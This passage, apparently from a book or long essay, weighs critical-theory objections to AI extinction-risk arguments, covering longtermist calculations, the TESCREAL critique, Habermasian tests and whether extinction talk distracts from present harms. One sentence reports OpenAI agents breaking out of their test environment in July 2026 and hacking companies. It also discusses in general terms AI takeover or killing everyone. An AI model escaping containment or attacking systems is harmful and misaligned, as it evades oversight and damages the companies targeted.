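Bostrom also considers a future in which human minds run on computers, and estimates that it would contain 10<sup>54</sup> years of life. He gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, but still concludes that a policy which lowered the risk by 10<sup>-20</sup> would be worth 10<sup>20</sup> lives, and so would do more good than saving a billion people. He multiplies incorrectly. At a century per life, his figures give 10<sup>30</sup> lives, which is ten billion times his answer. Since correcting such a large error makes no difference to his conclusion, the calculation is not much help in choosing between policies.

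The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill applied the same method to spending. Umbau's *Philosophy Against the Present*, a critical essay on longtermism, reports their conclusion that $100 spent on AI safety could be worth a trillion lives, far more than the same money would save if it bought bednets against malaria. They assume 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, and suppose that a billion dollars would lower the risk of catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point. (Umbau takes that last figure to be the chance of the catastrophe itself, but then the answer would not be a trillion.)

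### Counting only the living

If AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive now, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, about the death toll of the Second World War. That would be reason enough to try to prevent those deaths, even if one gives no weight to people who don't exist yet.

Leaving out future people does change how much a small reduction in risk is worth. Bostrom's imaginary policy would save 80 expected lives instead of a hundred million. Greaves and MacAskill's billion dollars would save 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each, while charity evaluators estimate that bednets save a life for around $5,000. Bednets are the better buy on these figures, but AI safety would be if the money lowered the risk ten times as much. The choice becomes an ordinary argument about public spending, and better evidence about the risk could change the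 answer.

Preventing extinction takes priority over nearly everything else only if one counts people not yet born, so critics of longtermism, such as the philosopher Alice Crary, have a substantive claim to dispute. But a serious chance of killing everyone is a serious matter even if only people alive today count. A critic can still dispute the 1 per cent figure, which is only a supposition, but that requires an argument about what AI can do, and objections to longtermist ethics don't help with it.

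### The link with transhumanism

Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and he built transhumanist hopes into his definition of existential risk. In 2002 he sorted these risks into four kinds, of which only the first necessarily kills anyone. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people live on but can never become posthuman. In a "shriek", they become posthuman in some narrow and undesirable way, and in a "whimper" a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value.

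Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that if people lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without much new technology, Bostrom would have to call that an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Few people would agree, which is a good reason to reject his definition.

The critique of instrumental reason is no reason to stop fearing human extinction. Hans Jonas, a Jewish philosopher who had studied under Martin Heidegger, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that modern technology had given people a new duty: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He based this duty on the human capacity for responsibility, which he thought must not be allowed to die out. He distrusted technological utopias and denied that anyone has a duty to perfect humanity. In *The Existential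 Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) use Jonas against Bostrom, and they are right that he would have rejected Bostrom's transhumanism. But Jonas also put the survival of humanity among the first duties of ethics, without calculating how much the future might be worth.

### Whose survival?

Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, applies *Dialectic of Enlightenment* to Bostrom. Horkheimer and Adorno held that enlightenment turns back into myth when people treat something they have made as beyond question, and Højme thinks Bostrom treats a piece of mathematics this way. Bostrom relies on Derek Parfit's claim that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Højme calls Parfit's population ethics "an instance of absolute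 mathematical truth par excellence". Anyone who accepts it must put extinction ahead of every other concern. Bostrom describes his advice to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb, but Højme calls this a ruse, because in the same paper Bostrom dismisses other good causes as "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

Parfit's claim, however, is a moral judgement that he argued for and other philosophers dispute. Multiplication cannot show whether a person who is never born has lost anything. Højme is more convincing when he says that once somebody questions Parfit's premise, existential risk loses its claim to come first for everyone. That is a sound objection to the far-future sum, but it does not affect the figure of 80 million expected deaths.

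Højme also asks who belongs to the humanity that Bostrom wants to save. Bostrom writes of "Earth-originating intelligent life", a term wide enough to cover descendants who are nothing like us. Højme, following Adorno, argues that such a broad concept leaves out the lives people are living now. He borrows the philosopher Judith Butler's notion of grievability. A life is grievable if other people would treat its end as a loss. The lives of people who can't count on food, shelter, or help when they are in trouble are not grievable in this sense.

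Højme imagines that an asteroid will hit the Earth in six months and that humanity can survive only by sending a few spacecraft to start a colony elsewhere. Even if this worked, almost everyone on Earth would die. He expects most of the seats to go to the wealthy, the powerful and the well connected, as places in government bunkers would have in the Cold War, and he is probably right.

But the example works only because nobody can stop the asteroid. If engineers could deflect it, they would save the poorest people along with the richest, as would preventing an AI from killing everyone. Højme's objection is good against people who offer space colonies as insurance against extinction, but much weaker against people who want to prevent extinction.

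Højme's suspicion has better support in a text he doesn't discuss. In a 2013 dissertation on the far future, the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead concluded that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country. He reasoned that people in rich countries are more productive and innovative, so their lives do more for later generations. Umbau finds this alarming, with some reason. Beckstead starts by valuing every life equally, but once he judges people by their effect on the far future, some matter more than others as means to it. Horkheimer's complaint about treating people as material fits this case well. Someone who worries about AI for the sake of people alive today has much less reason to rank people this way.

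### What "existential" used to mean

Schuster and Woods complain that in existential-risk studies "rational means quantification and mathematical calculation", and that much of the method comes from the kind of probability theory insurers use. They also find it strange that nobody in the field discusses what "existential" means, given how much philosophers have written about the word.

Existentialists from Søren Kierkegaard onwards used "existence" to mean the life of a particular person, who will die and has to decide what to make of that. Heidegger added that such a person is always involved with others and with a surrounding world, which he called care. Schuster and Woods conclude that exposure to loss is part of what gives a life its meaning. Bostrom hopes for beings who have left most of that exposure behind. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods call this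 a plan to "de-existentialize the human" and write that for Bostrom "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential". They compare it to a chess program that always wins, and doubt whether such a program is still playing a game.

The complaint about the word "existential" is weak. A reviewer for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, who finds the existentialist critique fruitful, still attributes the shared word to coincidence. Logicians have used the term "existential quantifier" for generations without needing to justify it in existentialist terms.

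The claim about loss is more interesting, but Schuster and Woods apply it too broadly. Parents did not care less about their children once vaccines made their survival to adulthood likely. A person who lived to 500 could still lose a friend or waste a decade. The argument applies at most to beings who could lose nothing, and it is hard to see how any technology would produce them.

Schuster and Woods also respond to a critic from the left, the philosopher Ray Brassier, who has Marxist commitments. Brassier wants people to use technology to remake the human condition for the sake of justice, and asks what is reasonable about simply accepting birth, suffering and death. Schuster and Woods answer that technologies powerful enough to do this might escape everyone's control, and that people might never be able to undo the result. This is a good answer, and it is very close to the last premise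 of the AI-risk argument, that one failure could be irreversible.

They also concede that "[w]e should be able to use calculative reason in assessing existential risks," so long as people criticise the reliance on statistical models too. In *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, a short summary of the book for CAPAS, a research centre in Heidelberg, Schuster grants that Bostrom is right to call for urgent study of these dangers.

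Schuster also thinks Bostrom and his followers are callous about disasters that humanity survives, such as genocides, which they class as catastrophes but not as existential risks. Bostrom gave good evidence for this charge in 2002, when he wrote that the world wars and AIDS, though tragic for the people affected, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He meant that they had hardly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or the long-term fate of the species. Even if that is true, it illustrates what Adorno meant by identity thinking, because an accurate total can leave out nearly everything that mattered about an event. But the category of existential risk doesn't depend on this remark, so Bostrom could withdraw it and keep the category.

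### Can anyone do without probabilities?

Umbau accuses longtermists of using probabilities to "feign objectivity". Cremer and Kemp make the same point more carefully. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Cremer and Kemp can't see how anyone would check this estimate, and they doubt that Ord's method justifies the scientific authority readers tend to give a number. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a review from within the field, concedes part of the problem, saying that the work has been "speculative and reliant on new and creative methods".

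Refusing to give a number does not remove the difficulty. A government that spends a hundred times as much on preparing for pandemics as on AI safety has judged how much each danger deserves, whether or not any official wrote down a probability. An unstated judgement is harder to challenge than an explicit figure, since readers can check a figure's arithmetic, as they can to find Bostrom's missing factor of ten billion. Critical theorists object to power that people cannot question, so they have their own reason to prefer the explicit figure.

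This defends stating probabilities, but not everything people do with them. A rough ranking needs only the judgement that one danger is more serious than another. The far-future calculations multiply a guess by an enormous number, and Cremer and Kemp illustrate the problem with the thought experiment Pascal's mugging. A stranger tells Pascal that he is a wizard and offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the chance that he isn't is above zero. If Pascal goes by expected value, a large enough promise will always persuade him to hand over the wallet.

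People who worry about AI usually answer that the probability in their case is not tiny. Cremer and Kemp correctly object that this sidesteps the puzzle of how to treat tiny probabilities. But a patient can take a 5 per cent chance of dying in surgery seriously without first solving that puzzle. It is a problem for people who would act on one chance in a billion billion.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests a way to make the estimates less arbitrary. One group would write detailed stories of how a catastrophe might unfold and what could limit it. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would then attach probabilities and costs to each story, and decision-makers would receive a summary. Separating the two roles is sensible because someone who has just invented a gripping disaster is badly placed to judge how likely it is. But underwriters normally learn from past claims, and there are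 none for human extinction.

### The future as an optimisation problem

The critics discussed so far object to particular calculations and definitions. In the Cambridge dissertation *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) asks what kind of thinking makes them seem natural. Hecker interprets the field using the work of Heidegger and two of his former students, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, who all wrote about technology in the decades after the Second World War. Heidegger thought that modern technology is a way of seeing as well as a set of tools. Seen this way, a forest appears as a supply of timber and a river as a supply of electricity, available on demand. He worried that people would come to see themselves in the same way.

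Hecker argues that existential-risk researchers turn the future into "a technological optimisation problem", because they measure possible futures by what technology could achieve in them. Bostrom's own definitions support this reading. He holds that if technical progress does not stop, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology could give them. His goal for humanity is "technological maturity", which he explains as the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control over nature". This goal is a very clear example of the instrumental reason that Horkheimer and Adorno criticised. Bostrom also says that without technology our chances of avoiding an existential catastrophe would be nil, but this is true only because he counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as such a catastrophe.

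The Heideggerian diagnosis is less useful to someone who has to decide what to do. If every technical precaution is another instance of the technological way of seeing, the diagnosis applies equally to a reckless AI company and to the engineers trying to make its systems safe, and so gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Anders is more helpful. He spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons because he believed they could end humanity. He thought people had become able to make far more than they could imagine or feel. A crew can drop a bomb that kills a hundred thousand strangers, but nobody can mourn them one by one. A figure such as 80 million expected deaths has the same defect, because the person who calculates it can do so easily and may feel nothing. Anders wanted people to train their imaginations until they could be properly afraid.

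Hecker uses this history to argue that the field is less new than its members suppose. Anders began writing about the end of humanity in the 1950s and Jonas in the 1970s, yet the astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2017 that only "a small community of serious thinkers" had seriously addressed existential risks. Both Anders and Jonas came to fear extinction through their distrust of technological thinking, so the fear itself is not a product of instrumental reason, though the charge fits Bostrom's way of measuring the danger much better.

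### Values inside the definition

Cremer and Kemp work in existential-risk studies and want to improve the field. They say it is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most total well-being, no matter who enjoys it. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and in a 2007 survey of transhumanists, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they object to a small group using its own values to decide which risks everyone else should run.

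Later definitions look more neutral. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's "long-term potential", and leaves open what that potential is. He wants people to make themselves safe first, and then take as long as they need to work out together what future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that this order is wrong, because people who haven't decided what their potential is can't tell which events would destroy it, or when they have become safe.

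Cremer and Kemp allow that Ord has an answer for some cases, since an asteroid strike would ruin almost anybody's idea of a good future. But that answer doesn't work for catastrophes other than extinction. Bostrom has argued that the world may need universal surveillance and policing to stop a few people from using some future technology to destroy it. People could disagree about whether this would prevent an existential catastrophe or be one. Cremer and Kemp also expect governments to abuse such powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the threat of nuclear war left the president alone able to order the use of nuclear weapons. Governments can exploit real dangers, and the threat of nuclear war was real, so this history is no evidence that AI is safe, but it is a good reason to look closely at what people propose to do about AI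 risk.

Cremer and Kemp would separate questions that the word "existential" combines. Scientists can study how likely human extinction is and what might cause it. Whether extinction would be bad, and why, is an ethical question, as is the choice between different kinds of society. The distinction would have some practical use, because journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, when it also covers futures in which people survive.

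This separation does not weaken the central worry about AI, because a system that killed everyone would be a disaster on almost any view. It does take a judgement about values to say that it would also be a disaster if people lived on under the permanent control of machines. Critical theorists should find that judgement easy to make, since those people would be living under domination.

Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field seldom asks how to stop a dangerous technology. Ord thought AI was the largest single risk and that slowing it down was a possible remedy, but he recommended more research on safe AI instead. Cremer and Kemp point out that states have given up technologies before. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines, and a 1976 treaty against such methods seems to have curtailed further research. AI is a harder case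 because companies expect to make a great deal of money from it, while nobody expected to profit from lengthening the monsoon.

The complaint fits the field's founding texts better than it fits what has happened since. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in April 2024, as Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy*. Amodei and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have since addressed how to slow AI down. Cremer and Kemp also wanted the public to deliberate about which risks to accept. There has been much less progress on that, and the best-known proposals for pacing AI have come from the people who build it.

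## Does talk of extinction protect the AI industry and hide present harm?

Some critics think it is no accident that the people who build AI also make the best-known proposals for controlling it. They say that warnings of extinction make AI companies look powerful and responsible, and draw attention away from the people those companies are already hurting. A critic who calls the warnings "ideology" for these reasons may be making any of three accusations, and each needs its own evidence.

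### Three ways to fault a belief

In a 1981 book on the Frankfurt School, the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished epistemic, functional and genetic criticism of ideology. As Buchanan and Levinson (2025) explain in *Theories of Ideology*, an epistemic critic attacks the way people come to hold a belief. A functional critic attacks the belief's effects, usually because it supports an unjust order. A genetic critic argues that anyone who learned how the belief arose and spread would reject it. Suppose a king's subjects believe that God chose him to rule. An epistemic critic would say that they have no good evidence for this, and a functional critic would say that the belief keeps them obedient. A genetic critic would say that they would reject the belief if they learned that the king pays the priests who teach it.

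Proving one of these charges does not prove the others, since priests paid by the king could, by luck, be teaching the truth. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes Geuss as saying that a critic of ideology faults a belief "for being false, for being a form of delusion", and not for being nasty or immoral. By that standard, a critic who has shown that a belief is convenient for rich people still has to show that it is false.

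Critics of AI risk make all three kinds of charge, often in the same paragraph:

| Charge | Kind | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The argument for AI risk rests on a confused idea of intelligence | Epistemic | A mistake in a premise that the argument needs |
| People who count future lives cannot see injustice | Epistemic | Injustices that their method misses |
| Talk of extinction protects AI companies | Functional | Laws, money or trust that companies gain from it |
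| Talk of extinction distracts from present harm | Functional | Less concern, money or lawmaking for present harm |
| The project of building general AI comes from eugenics | Genetic | A historical link, and a reason why the link discredits the project |

Buchanan and Levinson point out that a critic who makes such charges lives in the society she criticises, so its ideology may have distorted her judgement too. This is a practical problem in the AI debate because opposite beliefs can serve the same industry. A company looking for investors may gain if people think its product could overpower humanity, but a company facing new safety laws gains if people think the danger is science fiction. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses talk of extinction and holds that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths among the sick and starving. Whether a belief helps the industry is therefore no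 guide to whether it is true.

### What a calculation can miss

Alice Crary objects to longtermism on epistemic grounds and also criticises the function it serves. Her essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023), in *Radical Philosophy*, starts with an assumption that longtermists share with effective altruists. Both assume that a person can measure well-being from no particular place in society, or from what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the "point of view of the universe". Only such a measure would let them compare benefits to a child in Kenya, a battery hen and somebody who will live a million years from now.

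Crary objects that nobody can recognise structural injustice from a detached position. Anti-racist and Indigenous movements protest against obstacles that outsiders can't understand without learning how institutions created and maintain them. These institutions often hide the suffering they cause, so a detached observer is likely to leave them alone.

For example, a charity might find lead in a poor district's drinking water and calculate that filters are the cheapest way to protect each child, without ever learning that the city replaced the old pipes everywhere else. Residents who know that history will say that the city owes them new pipes. But the charity's analysts could read the history too, and might then conclude that a lawsuit would do more good than filters. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer defend effective altruism along these lines, saying that nothing in principle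 prevents its members from evaluating movements for justice.

Crary thinks the method itself rules this out. That is too strong, since an analyst can be impartial about whom to help and still study how they came to need help. But part of her objection is right. If filters and new pipes would prevent the same amount of illness, analysts who count only well-being must treat them as equally good, and cannot record that the city owes anybody anything. This omission matters a great deal when people decide how to respond to a danger, but less to the question of whether AI could kill everyone, because that would be a terrible loss on almost any theory of justice.

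Crary's most specific evidence concerns climate change. Toby Ord ranks it below AI as an existential risk, partly because he expects environmental damage to cause extinction only indirectly, through political instability that worsens other dangers. Crary can't see why that makes it less urgent. She suspects that AI ranks higher because, considered on its own, it looks like a problem longtermists could solve with the tools they already have, while a serious response to climate change would require social change that their donors would dislike.

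That suspicion is reasonable, but the ranking has a simpler explanation. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, points out that Ord puts the chance of climate change causing extinction at one in a thousand. Anyone who gives great weight to future generations should find even that figure alarming, and Brennan thinks a consistent longtermist would seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. The reason longtermists don't campaign for one is that they believe AI is much more likely to kill everybody. If they are wrong about that, their priorities are wrong too, but the mistake has little to do with their ethics.

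### Moral cover for AI companies

In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk at Delft in April 2026, Crary (2026) applies her functional charge to the AI industry. She argues that longtermists help AI companies launder their reputations. Many of these companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability in all or most domains. If AGI would lead to a future full of happy digital people, building it starts to look like the greatest act of charity in history, and any harm to workers, minorities or the climate along the way looks small. She quotes Elon Musk's remark that his own businesses "are philanthropy."

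Crary also examines where the funding comes from. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $14 million, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it $650 million in 2021. Crary believes that such gifts buy intellectual credibility and access to governments. In her 2023 essay, she grants that many longtermists are sincerely committed to their cause, which is what one would expect if longtermism is an ideology in the critical theorists' sense.

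Longtermism, however, is a poor defence for companies that are racing to build AGI. In 2022 Musk linked to Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" and called it "likely the most important paper ever written". In it, Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. Anyone who accepted this calculation would tell AI companies to slow down. Critics could use this point for an immanent critique, holding the companies' leaders to a doctrine that they praise in public and ignore at work.

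The funding also looks less suspicious given what it paid for. The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which is not what one would expect from a group protecting the industry. A functional critic can answer that a call for a voluntary pause does the companies no harm if everyone expects them to ignore it, and that the letter advertised how powerful their products were. That answer has some force, but it also implies that voluntary appeals are weak evidence for either side and that laws would be a better test.

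By Crary's own account, most AI leaders spoke of existential risk until recently, then moved towards accelerationism during Donald Trump's second term. If talk of extinction protects companies, these leaders gave up that protection as a friendly government took office. Perhaps they needed it only while strict laws seemed likely. Or perhaps some had meant what they said, and others had been repeating what people in power wanted to hear.

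### Gebru and Torres on the roots of AGI

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make the main criticism based on the origins of ideas about AI risk. The less familiar parts of their acronym TESCREAL are extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement; singularitarianism, whose followers expect machines to improve themselves until they far surpass humans; and cosmism, whose followers want to colonise space and re-engineer the universe. Torres worked in the longtermist community for years before turning against it. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the whole group.

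*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's account of how eugenics led to the pursuit of AGI. Early eugenicists, following the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. By the 1990s, genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within one generation instead of many, and transhumanists came to see AGI as a way to create beings superior to humans. Gebru and Torres conclude that people who want AGI are continuing the eugenic tradition, whether or not they know it. They also find the old prejudices in these communities today, citing their preoccupation with IQ and some members' support for Charles Murray, who is notorious for his writing on race and intelligence.

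Evidence that people hold racist views now should concern anyone who might give them power. Their ideas' historical links to eugenics prove much less. Galton also introduced the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to show that algorithms discriminate against Black people, and nobody thinks his eugenics makes those findings false. The origins of a claim matter when people have to take it on trust, as they do with a company's private tests of its own products, but much less when the argument is public and anyone can check its premises.

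Brennan replies in Asterisk that Gebru and Torres treat people who take part in the same conversation as if they shared a creed. Andreessen wants to build AI as fast as possible, while Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt it indefinitely. They disagree so sharply partly because both assume that AI will transform the world. A medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as the belief that citizens should elect their rulers. The label TESCREAL can help an outsider notice such assumptions, but it can't be used to infer what a particular person believes, since many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

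Other critics explain the focus on extinction by social position instead of ancestry. One critic cited by Bristow and colleagues says that AI will probably not hurt elites until it has hurt everybody else. This plausibly explains why wealthy people notice one danger before another. But privilege can also help people see what others miss. Buchanan and Levinson observe that the first people to challenge an accepted wrong, such as the early British abolitionists, have often been privileged, because they could withstand losing friends and business over it.

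Gebru and Torres have a better argument that does not depend on eugenics. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it must bear, but nobody can list everything that a machine meant for every task might do, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. They conclude that builders of AGI can't make it safe, and they recommend systems with a clearly defined purpose. Their argument is very close to P4, the premise that people cannot yet reliably give advanced AI the goals they intend, and someone who feared extinction could adopt their recommendation unchanged.

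They disagree with most AI safety researchers about how companies use the word "safety". In their view, a company that calls its work AI safety can present itself as humanity's protector "while simultaneously creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". Gebru's objection is also personal. In the Truthdig conversation, she complains that people who were once on the fringe of her field now control so much of the funding that they are "actually preventing me from doing my job". Her complaint is about the funding's effects, and budget data could confirm or refute it.

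### The extinction argument on trial

In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) use Habermas's three validity claims (truth, rightness and truthfulness) to test what they call the Existential Threat Argument. As they word it, the argument is that AGI surpassing human intelligence is possible, if not inevitable, and could lead to extinction if nobody controls it. They conclude that the argument falls short on all three validity claims.

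They reject the claim on philosophical grounds. They say that anyone who expects engineers to build an intelligent machine must believe that intelligence reduces to physics, so that we could explain a mind by the parts of a brain and how they interact. Drawing on the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, they call this the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part", and they argue that the person sees and thinks, not the brain. They add that poems consist of stanzas rather than ink, and that nobody could explain the financial crisis of 2008 by describing the movements of atoms. In their view, consciousness and intelligence depend on a living body and on shared meanings, so a machine that calculates which words tend to occur together has neither consciousness nor intelligence.

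Even if all of this is right, it does not show that a dangerous machine is impossible. People can make something without being able to explain it physically, as parents produce intelligent children without any theory of the brain. Westerstrand and colleagues also treat intelligence and consciousness as nearly the same thing, while P1 of the AI-risk argument requires only that a machine be much more capable than people. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and hacked companies, the hacks were a problem whether or not the agents understood anything.

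Westerstrand and colleagues partly concede this. They write that people could put AI in charge of nuclear weapons, and that it would then be an existential risk, but humans would be to blame. Blaming humans is fair, but it does not make the machine safer. It is still disputed whether an AI system could gain that sort of power without anyone deciding to hand it over, and the difference between ink and stanzas can't settle that dispute.

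Their second verdict, on truthfulness, rests on better evidence. They admit that they can't know what speakers really think, so they compare what speakers say with what they do. Sam Altman warned about AGI while running a company whose mission is to build it. Musk signed the letter asking for a pause while apparently investing in an AGI company of his own. OpenAI publicly called for regulation but lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. They also discuss the British government. Its deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the United Nations in September 2023 that experts agreed about the danger of extinction. The government also had an official strategy of making Britain "a global AI superpower", which gave it its own reasons to work closely with AI companies.

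This is a good reason to distrust Altman's account of what OpenAI wants, but it does not count against the argument itself, because thousands of people may make the same argument, some truthfully and some not. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google to make much the same argument. Some speakers who appear hypocritical may also be sincere, since a person can believe that AI is dangerous, that somebody will build it anyway, and that it would be better for someone careful to build it. That reasoning is very convenient for whoever uses it, and critics are right to press hard on it, but people often believe convenient things. Westerstrand and colleagues accept that some speakers mean what they say, so their verdict is that truthfulness is often lacking, not that it always is.

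On rightness, they argue that the extinction argument is legitimate only for people who accept both Western liberal individualism and a utilitarian concern for the far future. They point to low-paid workers in Kenya who labelled data for ChatGPT, and to AI products that Western companies bring into other countries without consulting the people there. These are strong objections to how companies build and sell AI, but weak objections to a warning about extinction, because extinction would kill Kenyans too, and people can want to survive without being liberals or utilitarians.

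Critical theorists' attack on individualism also undermines their own test for valid norms. Habermas's test gives everyone affected by a norm equal standing to object to it, which is a good part of what liberals mean by equal individual rights. A Kenyan data worker who wants to refuse the terms of her job needs that standing more than most people do.

The test of rightness works better on a particular proposal than on a prediction. Whether AI might kill everyone doesn't depend on who accepts the claim, but people can object that it is unfair to let a few companies and two or three governments manage the danger. In October 2023, 122 civil society organisations raised such an objection in a letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that industry voices dominated his AI summit while the concerns of the people they represented went unheard, and this complaint would have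 been just as fair if every warning at the summit were true.

### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it. The editors' advice assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024.

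They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. They asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

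The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

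In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against 0.05). The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Together, these results suggest that extinction stories lower people's ratings of immediate harms only slightly, if at all.

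Some supporters of AI safety have claimed more. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the study as evidence that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes says more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is wise, because the experiments measured only one kind of distraction. Asking participants about biased algorithms draws their attention to the problem, whatever they have just read. To find out whether extinction stories distract people from other harms, researchers would have to ask an open question, such as what worries them most about AI, and ask it again some weeks later. Gebru's complaint, moreover, was about funders. A foundation has a fixed budget and a parliament has a fixed number of days,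 so a grant or a hearing for one problem may well leave less money or time for another, even if the public worries about both.

Westerstrand and colleagues describe what may be a case of distraction in government. In September 2023, Britain disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics without announcing it. It also set up a task force on advanced AI, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, which recruited many of its experts from AI companies and from organisations concerned with extinction. The timing is suggestive, but a government that wanted to please the industry might have closed the ethics board anyway. According to Bristow and colleagues, people in AI safety dispute that they receive the larger share of resources. Comparing grants and parliamentary time before and after 2023 in several countries would do more to settle the question than another survey.

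Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want stronger AI laws, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, and that concern grows when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction is a poor way to distract the public from present harm, but a company that feared public anger might still prefer its critics to talk about extinction because it moves people less.

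A person can also take both kinds of danger seriously and still dislike how companies talk about them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that powerful AI carries long-term risks. They object to arguing about "superintelligence" in the abstract, and want to hold people accountable for the systems they build and use. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that companies such as OpenAI took up the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Companies that advertise a machine able to do anything have little reason to object when people ask whether it could harm them.

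### When companies ask for rules

In September 2026, Dario Amodei went beyond warnings and called for a slowdown, and fellow AI company heads Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, Amodei proposed binding laws that would also let the government block risky training runs. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of its own regulation and using it to its advantage.

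Many critics on the left have made the same accusation, but Sacks would leave companies freer to build, while critics such as Crary and Gebru want stronger control over them. Sacks is a technology investor, so anyone who judges a claim by the interests behind it should be as wary of his claims as of Amodei's.

It is easy to argue that laws written around catastrophe are a form of regulatory capture. Anthropic can pay for risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators that a small rival might not be able to afford. Amodei also suggested that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and a rule that slows every company tends to help the leader. Such laws might also do nothing about biased hiring software or underpaid data work, while allowing politicians to say they have dealt with AI.

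People who take the request for rules at face value can point out that most of the burden would fall on the few companies with the most powerful systems, including Anthropic. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to let officials stop its own training runs, especially under a government whose advisers distrust it. The motives of an industry that asks for safety rules are harder to interpret than those of one that fights them, as American steamboat owners did for decades.

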